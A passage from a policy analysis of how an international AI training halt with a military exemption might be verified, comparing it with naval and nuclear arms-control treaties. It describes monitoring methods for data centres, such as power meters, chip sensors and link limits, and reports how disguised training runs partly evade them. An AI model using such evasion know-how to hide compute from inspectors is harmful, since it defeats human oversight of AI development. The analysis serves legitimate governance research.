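Returning exempted material to inspection would work poorly for chips. When submarine fuel is returned, inspectors can at least tell whether someone has opened the reactor. Chips would keep no record of what was done with them, so that record would have to be collected during the exempt period, through tamper-proof logs or measurements taken outside the building.

Suppliers could add some pressure by adapting the AUKUS rule that no fuel moves before the arrangement exists. They could easily apply it to advanced chips, sending none to an exempt military site until the inspectors and the state have agreed terms. This would work for countries that import advanced chips, but it would do little to restrain the United States, which designs most of them, or China, which is building its own industry.

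The most practical lesson may be that negotiators would need to settle the military terms before a halt took effect, or require the ministry's chips to stay under inspection until they did. In 1971, states left the details of paragraph 14 for later, and Australia's talks have now lasted more than three years without an agreed text. That delay has been tolerable because no fuel can move until the talks finish. Chips, however, would already be running in military data centres when a halt began, and better algorithms would make any secret training run more powerful while the talks went on.

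## Checking a military data centre without seeing its secrets

If military chips stayed under inspection, inspectors at a classified data centre would need to establish that no banned training was happening there, without learning what the ministry's models were for. Meanwhile, the ministry would be lawfully running existing models and training narrow ones in the same building.

If the agreement required the chips to stay off, inspectors would only need to confirm that no power reached them. If the site were allowed only to run models, any sign of training would be a violation. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) notes that even an agreement to monitor large training runs while allowing inference requires inspectors to tell the two apart. A military allowance would make some training lawful, so inspectors would also have to work out how large each run was and,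 if the agreement limited runs by function, what the model was learning to do.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared work took place, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat would look for the weakest check, so the system is only about as strong as that check.

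Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that tap the network, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They think states could use the methods that rely on people fairly soon, but a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until much more research is done. They consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. This scope suits a halt that leaves small military systems alone, at least until better algorithms make dangerous runs possible at a smaller scale.

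*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how states might verify several possible agreements. The think tank IAPS, whose staff contributed, says the study made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics.

### Measuring power and heat

When thousands of chips train a model together, they draw high power while computing, then briefly draw less while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no such steady rhythm, because users' requests arrive irregularly.

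Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the cycle in simulated readings from a meter on a whole data centre. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of runs in five-minute observations, with a 1% false-alarm rate. They tried eight ways of disguising a run. The most effective hid it in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise increased the computation needed for training by 93–267%.

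The simulated site included eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which used a tenth of its peak computing power. A ministry's data centre would look much like this if it trained a few drone recognisers alongside a large language service. But the meter detects a regular rhythm whether or not the training is banned, so training a lawful satellite model on most of the site would also set off the alarm.

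Sensors on individual chips can pick up more detail. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a probe on the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip to distinguish training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of chip to test detection software fitted only to recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. The software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

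One false alarm is not enough to estimate the rate reliably. But if every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre produced false alarms that often, inspectors would get more than 1,000 an hour. They would have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run should cause.

This method also needs honest recordings of everything the site is allowed to do. If the recordings include training, the software can learn to treat training as normal and miss a banned run with no sign that it has failed. Kimpson tested this as a form of cheating, but a military allowance would create the same problem lawfully, because narrow training would be permitted. The software might still distinguish a small image model's training from a language model's, but Kimpson's tests don't show whether it can, because they used one small language model for all the AI work. Running narrow training on separate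 small clusters would avoid the problem, because any training on the main machines would then be a violation.

Power readings are less useful for estimating how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone only weakly limit how much computation an operator could hide. Rerunning the declared work and placing further restrictions on the operator greatly narrowed the uncertainty. Measuring heat adds little to power readings, because nearly all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat, and a building warms and cools too slowly to follow a one-second cycle.

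None of these four experiments took place in a working data centre. Meters would reveal no code or data, but a continuous power record would show when a targeting centre was busiest. A rival might treat a sudden rise in power use as a warning of an attack.

### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by restricting the connections between chips, and they could check these restrictions without examining any software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing chips into pods of perhaps a hundred, with fast links within each pod and slow links between pods. The slow links would carry a model's inputs and outputs but not the much larger data flows that training needs. The aim would be to make a large run take, for example, 100 times longer.

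These limits would leave room for narrow training. Scher and colleagues assume 10^15 useful FLOP per second per chip. At that speed, a pod of 100 H100s would complete a 10^22 FLOP run in 28 hours, a 10^23 FLOP run in 12 days and a 10^24 FLOP run in 116 days. Technicians could add the restrictions to chips already in use, but it would be hard to run the largest models on very small pods.

Better training methods could weaken this approach. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) warns that methods needing little communication between clusters make training harder to detect and shut down. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimates that training over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale runs technically feasible but doubts that decentralised developers will gather enough computing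 power this decade. That doubt applies less to an armed force that already owns the chips. The MIRI draft would restrict research on distributed training that could take place outside monitored facilities, so how well the link limits work would depend partly on those restrictions.

### Declared work and reruns

Article VII of the MIRI draft could require operators to declare what their chips did and allow inspectors to rerun some of that work to see whether the results match. Small rounding differences between runs have made this check less reliable, because an operator might hide extra work behind them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports a way to predict a language model's exact outputs across four types of Nvidia chip.

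A rerun needs the model and its inputs, which at a targeting centre could include intercepted messages. Baker and colleagues suggest using a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that the two sides secure together. Inspectors would supply and protect the machines, while the ministry would control the building, supervise the people working there and block unauthorised signals. Large amounts of data could go in, but only a short answer, such as pass or fail, could come out.

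The most promising way to enforce a rule based on function is to have an agreed program check the training data. It could confirm that a navy's data contained only sonar recordings without inspectors hearing them. But the navy would have to put its data and model on a computing cluster supplied by its rival, and it would want to examine the machines closely. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed building such clusters as an open problem.

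Reruns confirm that declared work happened, but they cannot rule out undeclared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring all data at the link between a data centre and the outside world. That would require fewer foreign devices inside a military site than monitoring every chip, but it would not show whether the work was allowed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes much more intrusive checks, including software that examines every prompt and output for forbidden research. A defence ministry would almost certainly refuse this unless the software ran in something like a trusted cluster.

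### Security features in the chips

Chips could keep their own signed records of which models and data they used. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually give inspectors the clearest view of a chip's work, because they would not have to infer it from outside the chip. But existing security features have often failed, and each side would have to trust hardware that the other might have designed or altered. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion, at $30,000 each.

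Simpler software can read a chip's existing counters, such as its power use and memory. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which this method identified training with 98.2% accuracy, though accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. Scher and colleagues expect that better on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop and more time to install.

Article VII also allows for chips that the Executive Council could switch off remotely. Because the Council acts by consensus, China could not lawfully disable American chips on its own. American commanders would still worry that Chinese hackers might find a way to use the switch during a war.

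### Inspectors, interviews and spies

Governments could send inspectors now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as ready to use, but describes it as labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates it as established but invasive. Resident inspectors, like the two that the American nuclear regulator stations at each plant site, could partly fill the gaps between visits. Inspectors at a data centre could count chips, examine cables and guard the cameras and seals, but they could not tell what a chip was calculating by looking at it.

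The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent for keeping inspectors outside. It let the United States and the Soviet Union monitor the gates of each other's former missile factories for thirteen years. Inspectors could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and sometimes X-ray them, but could not enter the factory. A team outside a data centre could similarly measure power, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues think this would give some clues but not reasonable assurance.

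Interviews and whistleblowers work best when a secret project needs many people. Google listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models, and OpenAI listed 287 for GPT-4. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors meet employees regularly in person and limit their questions to an agreed scope, so that the interviews don't become general spying. But defence ministries already vet their staff and can prosecute them for talking.

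Governments can gather intelligence on data centres without the other side's consent. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Finding a site does not reveal what it is being used for, and allies may have to take another government's evidence on trust.

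### Reinforcement learning and ordinary use

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell training from inference. The model produces many attempts at a task, the developers' software scores them, and a short update adjusts the model's parameters. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that most of the running time goes into producing the attempts, which is inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, 2026) reports that developers often use the same software for this as for serving ordinary users.

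Inspectors could look for differences between training and ordinary use. Gholipour notes that a trainer controls when batches of tasks begin and often repeats tasks, whereas ordinary requests arrive from outside. But an intelligence agency that processes each day's drone footage overnight also works in planned batches, so inspectors might have to rely on spotting the updates to the model, which take up little of the training time.

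Reinforcement learning was responsible for the large gain between DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, so it is among the most important things to control. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that the effects of growing inference depend crucially on whether developers use it to serve users or to train models inside the laboratory. A treaty should count the computation used to generate the model's attempts as well as the computation used to update it, or a large training run could be recorded as a small one.

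The check would be easier for a model that a ministry agreed not to change. Inspectors could keep a digital fingerprint of its parameters and rerun samples of its work to confirm that the site was still using the same version. But armed forces would want to update their models with new intelligence, and each lawful update would change the fingerprint.

### Lighter access for sensitive sites

Article VII of the MIRI draft makes continuous on-site verification the default but does not require the same access at every site. Under paragraph 5, the Technical Body would vary its methods according to how sensitive a site was and how likely its owner was to use it for AI. A sensitive site might have more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits. Unlike the exemption for submarine fuel, this would keep the site under verification.

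Scher and colleagues note that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, even of large computers that have nothing to do with AI. Inspectors would still have to confirm that no dangerous work was taking place. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that treating military sites differently could harm the agreement "if it is viewed as unfair". A cloud company might have to let in foreign inspectors every day while a military site with the same chips did not. Smaller countries might also suspect that the United States and China would decide which sites counted as sensitive to suit themselves.

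Lighter access also replaces inspectors with technical methods that are not ready, at the sites rivals would suspect most. Scher and colleagues say that, with current technology, verification would probably need continuous on-site monitoring or chips that stay off. Paragraph 3 requires owners to turn chips off when the Technical Body cannot get sufficient assurance. If applied strictly, that rule could shut down a military site whose owner had insisted on lighter access, but the United States and China could each veto a shutdown of their own sites.

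A better agreement would allow less intrusive inspections in return for stricter physical limits. A ministry could, for example, accept smaller pods and fewer chips to keep foreign inspectors away from its software. It would lose some computing capacity but keep its secrets, and its rivals would have less need to know what the software was doing.

### Transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that disclosure can shift the balance of power, because an inspector who looks for banned weapons at a base may also learn how to attack it. Vaynman and Volpe build on this more general argument when they describe the conflict between detection and disclosure.

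They model two states, one of which might secretly arm while the other watches. Without inspections, a deal is possible only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of trying. S is the value the two states save by avoiding conflict or an arms race. W is what the cheat could expect from a conflict once armed, V is what it could expect if the deal collapsed, and δ discounts future gains. The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

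Inspections raise τ, which makes cheating less attractive. But they may improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war, which could tempt it to break the deal and attack. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three historical cases. Iraq obstructed inspections after the 1991 Gulf War even though it had no banned weapons left to hide, because it feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor without the other's help, and accepted inspections when they would reveal little beyond compliance.

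A state might accept disclosing the location of a military data centre, since Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Training data would reveal much more. Trusted clusters and outside meters are meant to raise τ without exposing such information. If they work, military AI may be easier to inspect than Coe and Vaynman's history suggests, but a defence ministry would first have to believe that they work.

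### How much warning would remain

The amount of monitoring a halt needs depends on how quickly a state could break out. At the same assumed speed per chip, the time in seconds is:

time = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 10^15)

For 10,000 H100-equivalents and 10^24 FLOP, that is 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 116 days | 3.2 years |
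| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

Experiments and post-training would take extra time, but a state could do some of that work in secret. The table is therefore a reasonable guide to the part of the work that sensors might detect.

Suppose a ministry began a 10^24 FLOP training run on 10,000 chips at a site with a power meter but no resident inspectors. Without disguise, the run might trigger an alarm from the meter within minutes. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach a site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, so even a team already at the airport could arrive with only about 16 hours of the run left. With the most effective disguise, the alarm might take a day, but the run would take two to four times as long. Inspectors could still arrive before it finished, although they would have no authority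 to stop it.

A run of 10^24 FLOP would break the agreement without necessarily producing anything better than the models that armed forces already had. A state seeking a real lead might need closer to 10^26 FLOP, which would take 100,000 chips about 12 days. An alarm on the first day would leave its rivals 11 days to confirm the violation and respond. But if algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, the same capability would need only 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP two years later. The run would then take less than eight hours, and inspectors might arrive after it had ended.

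Limiting link speeds would help more than faster alarms. If the limits made training 100 times slower, even a later run that would otherwise take about seven hours would take about a month. The ministry could install faster links first, but inspectors living on site or watching by camera would have a chance to notice the work before training began.

In Coe and Vaynman's inequality, detecting a violation helps only if it happens before the effort succeeds. The chance of this is τ(1 − λ), where τ is the chance of detecting the effort and λ is the chance that it succeeds first. If a state can finish a training run between one inspection and the next, λ is close to 1 and even perfect detection adds almost nothing. Coe and Vaynman assume that arming usually takes many periods, which gives the other side time to react. For military data centres, negotiators would have to create that time by limiting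 the number of chips or the links between them, so that training takes longer.

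## The Washington Naval Treaty: competition moved to the ships still allowed

Even a perfectly verified training halt would leave armed forces free to compete in everything it permitted. Navies did this between the world wars. In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. The ban held, but the five navies kept competing in cruisers and aircraft carriers.

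### What the treaty stopped

The Washington Naval Treaty's strictest rules covered capital ships, which it defined as warships, other than aircraft carriers, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or had guns larger than 8 inches. These were battleships and the faster, more thinly armoured battle cruisers. The treaty limited total capital ship tonnage to 525,000 each for the United States and the British Empire and 315,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3, and to 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches. The full text is in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

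Japan's admirals doubted that a fleet 60% the size of America's could win a battle in the Pacific. In an essay for the U.S. Naval Institute, the historian Roger Dingman explains that Japan accepted the ratio in return for a freeze on fortifying many Pacific islands, which deprived an advancing American fleet of forward bases. A country whose models lagged when a training halt began might ask for similar compensation, such as a cap on its rival's chips.

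The treaty's scrapping list for the United States, reproduced on ibiblio, has 28 ships, 13 of them unfinished. By early 1925, according to Time, the navy had sold 24 ships for scrap. They had cost $197 million and brought in $2.3 million.

The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Governments told each other when they began building a capital ship and how large it would be. A battleship took years to build, in a shipyard that foreigners could often observe.

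The treaty also restricted improvements to the ships that navies kept. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each ship, but with a few exceptions they could not fit larger main guns or thicker side armour. The MIRI draft's limit on post-training has the same purpose. Without it, developers could keep upgrading existing models under a ban on new ones.

### Cruisers grew to the limit

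Britain wanted 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018). The delegates gave up on limiting the number of cruisers and instead limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. They did not limit the number of destroyers or submarines either.

Navies soon treated the maximum size as the standard. A U.S. Naval Institute article (1931) called the 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns "a type no navy could subsequently afford to be without", although nothing in the First World War had shown European navies that they needed it. Admirals wanted these ships because they were the most powerful in their class that the treaty allowed and because other navies had them.

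In February 1927 the British Empire had 11 cruisers under construction, Japan had six and the United States had two, according to Hansard (1927), the record of British parliamentary debates. Ten years later the five signatories had 59 cruisers with 8-inch guns built or under construction, according to a British government count in Hansard (1937).

| Country | Capital ships allowed in 1922 (tons) | Aircraft carriers allowed in 1922 (tons) | Cruisers with 8-inch guns in 1937 |
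|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 18 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 15 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 12 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 7 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 7 |

At up to 10,000 tons each, the 59 cruisers could have totalled 590,000 tons, about a third of the capital ship tonnage the treaty allowed the same navies. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022), by a former Pentagon official, argues that limits in one area usually shift competition to another. It quotes the historian Sadao Asada, who wrote that Japan intended its heavy cruisers as "substitutes" for battleships.

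The treaty did not start the cruiser competition. Japan laid down 19 cruisers between November 1918 and April 1925, according to Hansard (1925), and some of them predated the treaty. Not every navy joined in at once. Under President Coolidge, Congress authorised eight large cruisers but paid for only two. According to the 1931 article, the new type was driving up spending in every class of ship, but Dingman reports that historians now generally agree the treaties reduced defence spending. The cruiser rivalry was therefore probably cheaper than the battleship race it replaced.

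### Battle cruisers that became aircraft carriers

The treaty capped aircraft carriers too, but according to a U.S. Navy history page, the carrier allowances were mostly empty when the treaty began, while the battleship allowances were mostly full.

To save money, the treaty let each navy convert two capital ships it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers of up to 33,000 tons, 6,000 tons above the usual maximum. The United States converted the unfinished battle cruisers Lexington and Saratoga. At 33,000 tons each, they took up almost half the American carrier allowance.

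Japan converted the unfinished battle cruiser Akagi into an aircraft carrier, which later served as flagship of the force that attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* notes that the main targets were battleships of the kind the treaty had regulated. The treaty had allowed such conversions to avoid waste, and this concession helped navies develop the carrier, which would replace the battleship.

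### The London treaty and Japan's withdrawal

A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit cruisers, partly because British and American delegates quarrelled over the ships' size, guns and numbers. The three largest navies tried again in London in 1930. Their agreement, the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (available on NavWeaps), extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936 and capped the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It allowed the United States 18 cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, the British 15 and Japan 12. The Americans had planned 23, according to an April 1930 news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

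The London treaty also extended the definition of an aircraft carrier to include those of 10,000 tons or less, which the Washington treaty had left out. A warship of between 600 and 2,000 tons was exempt from the London limits only if it had no torpedoes, no gun above 6.1 inches, no more than four guns above 3 inches and a design speed of 20 knots or less. Negotiators could likewise define exempt military AI by several features at once.

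The caps on heavy cruisers worked. In the 1937 count, all three navies had exactly the number that the London treaty allowed. But France and Italy had not accepted these caps, and competition moved again, this time to lighter cruisers. Japan gave each Mogami-class cruiser fifteen 6.1-inch guns, which kept the ships in the lighter category, and replaced the guns with 8-inch ones after the treaties expired. A government could prepare similarly for the end of a training halt by designing permitted data centres so that technicians could quickly add the fast links needed for training.

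Extending the limits also greatly weakened support for the treaties in Tokyo. Admiral Kanji Katō, the navy's chief of staff, insisted on at least 70% of American strength in cruisers. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to get the treaty approved. Six weeks later an attacker shot him, and he eventually died of the wound. Katō's faction gradually drove the treaty's supporters out of influential positions in the navy.

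Japan then demanded a common upper limit for the three largest navies. In December 1934 it gave the two years' notice required to end the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 its delegates walked out of a second London conference. Both treaties' limits on shipbuilding expired on 31 December 1936. Dingman also blames the American and British leaders, who no longer thought the limits essential to their security and made little effort to save them.

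### Failure or useful years

Samuel Eliot Morison, an American admiral and historian, condemned the treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless. Costlow adds that Congress was reluctant to pay for new ships while it expected further limits, so the United States built less than the treaties allowed. By 1941 Japanese planners believed they had to attack before the American navy grew too strong. On this view, the treaties hurt the countries that took them as a reason to relax. A defence ministry could make the same objection to a training halt if its own government cut military AI budgets while a rival developed military AI as far as the halt allowed.

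Many Japanese who lived through the war, by contrast, thought that Japan had prospered under the limits and might have avoided war if its politicians had stood up to the admirals. Dingman credits the limits with making American admirals more inventive, since they had to plan a Pacific war without fortified bases on the way. The Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025) summarises the naval historian John Jordan's case that the treaty achieved its limited aims, and argues that it is unfair to blame a treaty about ships for the Second World War.

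The disagreement is largely about what the treaty was for. It stopped a battleship race for about 15 years but did not prevent war in the Pacific. A training halt would have a narrower purpose than peace, so its supporters could reasonably count 15 years without a more dangerous model as a success, even if military rivalry continued.

Costlow warns that such agreements tend to ratify decisions governments have already made. In 1921, Britain and Japan were short of money and knew they could not outbuild the United States. This suggests that governments would agree to a halt more easily if they already doubted they could win or afford the race, and that the halt might fail once one of them changed its mind.

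### Where military AI spending might go

Under a halt, armed forces would probably spend more on chips to run the models they already had. Companies with half-built training clusters would have a strong case for converting them to this use, much as navies converted their battle cruisers. The Pentagon's AI chief already worries about running short of computing capacity.

Larger fleets of chips would make the halt easier to break. A million H100-equivalents could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 28 hours, compared with 12 days for 100,000. Building more cruisers did not make the naval treaty's battleship limits easier to break in this way, because cruisers could not be combined into a battleship.

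Training limits might also become targets, as the 10,000-ton limit did. Laboratories would have reason to train just below the approval threshold, make each narrow system as broad as they could, and combine several such systems.

Drones are the clearest case of competition already under way. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. It would be the American military's 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Hegseth promised the "fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" (Weeks 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command' To Leverage 'Super Intelligence'*, Antiwar.com). Each service will set up its own component of the command.

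*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memorandum of 30 November gave the command until 1 October 2027 to begin operating. The command's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned weapons while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. Congress would have to authorise a new combatant command, but the memorandum says Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

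The command is evidence of strong demand for autonomous weapons, but not that a halt would increase that demand, because no halt exists. The MIRI draft would also allow most of what the command plans to buy. Separate rules might restrain some of this competition, and governments agreed in November to start drafting such rules for autonomous weapons.

### Whether the rivalry is a tolerable price

Supporters of a military allowance could accept this competition in exchange for a halt. They could argue from MIRI's main concern, which is loss of control. A drone's recogniser can find a vehicle in an image, but it cannot plan, do AI research or resist its owner, and buying a million drones does not change that. More drones could still make wars easier to start and kill more civilians. But governments have some experience of limiting such harms and would survive most failures and be able to correct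 them, whereas they might not survive losing control of a superintelligence.

This is a good argument for leaving small drone systems out of a halt. It is much weaker for large numbers of chips, which could train a banned model or run thousands of copies of an existing one to do AI research. It is also weaker for cyber agents and other systems that armed forces build on general-purpose models. Negotiators could therefore leave drones uncapped and limit the number of chips in military service, as the London treaty limited heavy cruisers.

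They would do better to set that cap when the halt begins. The cap on cruisers came eight years after the Washington treaty, and by then Japan's admirals regarded their cruisers as essential. Military AI is acquiring similar defenders. The November memorandum ordered officials to instruct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December and to nominate the new command's first permanent commander by 7 January.

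## Nuclear test bans and the fissile material cut-off: stopping new work and keeping existing weapons

Governments can make a ban easier for armed forces to accept by promising to fund the work it still allows. The United States did this when it limited nuclear testing. It signed three main agreements between 1963 and 1996, each banning more tests than the last, and none required it to give up a weapon. The proposed fissile material cut-off would end the production of uranium and plutonium for bombs, but it has made almost no progress since 1995, largely because states with big stocks would keep their advantage.

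### Three limits on testing

| Agreement | Tests it banned | Weapons work it left lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | In the atmosphere, in space and under water | Underground tests of any size, if the fallout stayed inside the country |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Underground, above 150 kilotons | Underground tests up to 150 kilotons, about ten Hiroshima bombs |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), 1996 | All nuclear explosions | Simulation, experiments without a self-sustaining chain reaction, and production of warheads |

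Negotiators allowed underground tests in the 1963 test ban so that it could be monitored without on-site checks. *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Medalia, 2009), a study for the US Congress, recounts that talks on a full ban broke down over how to monitor underground tests. In their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963), addressed to the defense secretary, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, held that a full ban without adequate on-site checks would be incompatible with national security.

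Weapons development then continued underground. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, concludes that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. In 1971 a Pentagon official said these tests had made possible two new missiles, Poseidon and Minuteman III, that could reach defended targets.

The 1974 limit is the closest nuclear parallel to a compute threshold, and it was hard to verify. Seismologists estimate the size of an underground explosion from the magnitude of the tremor. In Nevada, a yield of Y kilotons produces a magnitude m of roughly:

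m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

A test at the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit registered a seismic magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada but about 6.1 at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, because the rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of the signal. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Soviet reading would have estimated nearly 500 kilotons, more than three times the limit. The United States insisted on stronger verification before the Senate approved the treaty in 1990, sixteen years after it was negotiated. Inspectors who had to infer FLOP from power readings could face similar disputes over the conversion.

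### How the Joint Chiefs came to accept the 1963 ban

In August 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff judged the finished treaty against four conditions, set out in their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The first was that the Soviet Union did not have, and could not gain, an important technical lead that the United States could not overcome under the treaty. The second was that successful Soviet cheating would not seriously upset the military balance. The third was that the United States could withdraw without undue delay. The fourth was that the treaty would bring compensating advantages elsewhere if it did not fully meet the first two.

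The treaty did not fully meet the chiefs' conditions. They thought the Soviet Union was ahead in very large weapons and that the treaty would stop the United States from catching up. Soviet scientists could use underground tests to close the probable American lead in small battlefield weapons. But the chiefs believed that American forces as a whole were clearly superior in strategic nuclear war. They expected the treaty to slow the spread of nuclear weapons and perhaps widen the split between Moscow and Beijing, and decided that these gains outweighed the technical losses.

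The Joint Chiefs of Staff worried most about how their own country would behave under the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. They feared "a euphoria in the West" that would reduce vigilance and military spending, so they asked for four safeguards. President Kennedy promised these safeguards in a letter to Senate leaders, which won over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

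President Clinton drew up a similar list in 1995, before the United States signed the CTBT.

| Purpose | Joint Chiefs, 1963 | Clinton, 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons work | Aggressive underground testing to improve weapons | A Stockpile Stewardship programme to keep existing weapons safe and reliable |
| Skills | Modern laboratories that attract scientists | Modern laboratories that attract scientists |
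| Readiness | Facilities to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly | The basic capability to resume banned tests |
| Watching others | Better detection of violations and knowledge of Soviet and Chinese work | Research on detection, and wider intelligence on nuclear programmes |
| Leaving | No safeguard, since the treaty allowed withdrawal on 90 days' notice | Readiness to withdraw if officials could no longer certify a critical weapon |

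The 1963 safeguards did not all last. Keeping crews and equipment ready for atmospheric tests was expensive, and underground testing had made such tests less useful. In 1976 President Ford reduced the requirement from being able to resume atmospheric testing promptly to keeping a "basic capability", and in 1993 Congress banned spending on that capability. A defence ministry negotiating over AI might ask for its safeguards to be written into law and funded.

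### Clinton's safeguards and the Senate's refusal

The comprehensive ban left no lawful place to test. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980) records that the chiefs advised against such a ban in March 1977. By October 1999 they had changed their position, and their chairman, General Henry Shelton, told senators that they supported ratification "with the safeguards package".

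Clinton's promises could not bind later presidents, so Senate Democrats moved to write the safeguards into the resolution of ratification through an amendment presented by Joe Biden. The Senate adopted it without opposition. Jesse Helms, a leader of the campaign against the treaty, had no objection to the safeguards. The Senate then rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting present. Approval required a two-thirds majority.

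Medalia sets out three main arguments against ratification:

- Other countries could conduct secret tests that affected the military balance.
- Strong American nuclear forces discourage allies from building their own.
- Only testing can show for certain that a weapon works as intended.

The safeguards funded better detection, which addressed the argument about secret tests, but they could not satisfy the many senators who doubted that simulation could replace explosive testing. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs had kept testing, the activity they valued most, by moving it underground, whereas in 1999 the administration was offering simulation in its place.

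A training halt with a military allowance would fall between these two cases. Armed forces could continue post-training existing models, as the superpowers continued testing underground, but could not train a new frontier model by any route. If negotiators left more alternative routes open, defence ministries would agree more easily, but the halt would restrict less.

### What Stockpile Stewardship bought

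The United States had already stopped testing by the time of the vote. Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium in 1992, and the last American test was in September of that year. In 1993 Congress created the Stockpile Stewardship programme to preserve the country's nuclear weapons expertise. Its scientists study ageing warheads with computer models and subcritical experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction.

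From fiscal year 1996 through 2008, Congress appropriated $68.9 billion for this work, or about $5.3 billion a year, slightly more than presidents had asked for. The money helped pay for the world's largest laser, an X-ray machine that photographs mock warhead cores as they implode, and some of the fastest computers ever built. By 2009 the secretaries of defense and energy had assured the president 13 times that the weapons were safe and reliable.

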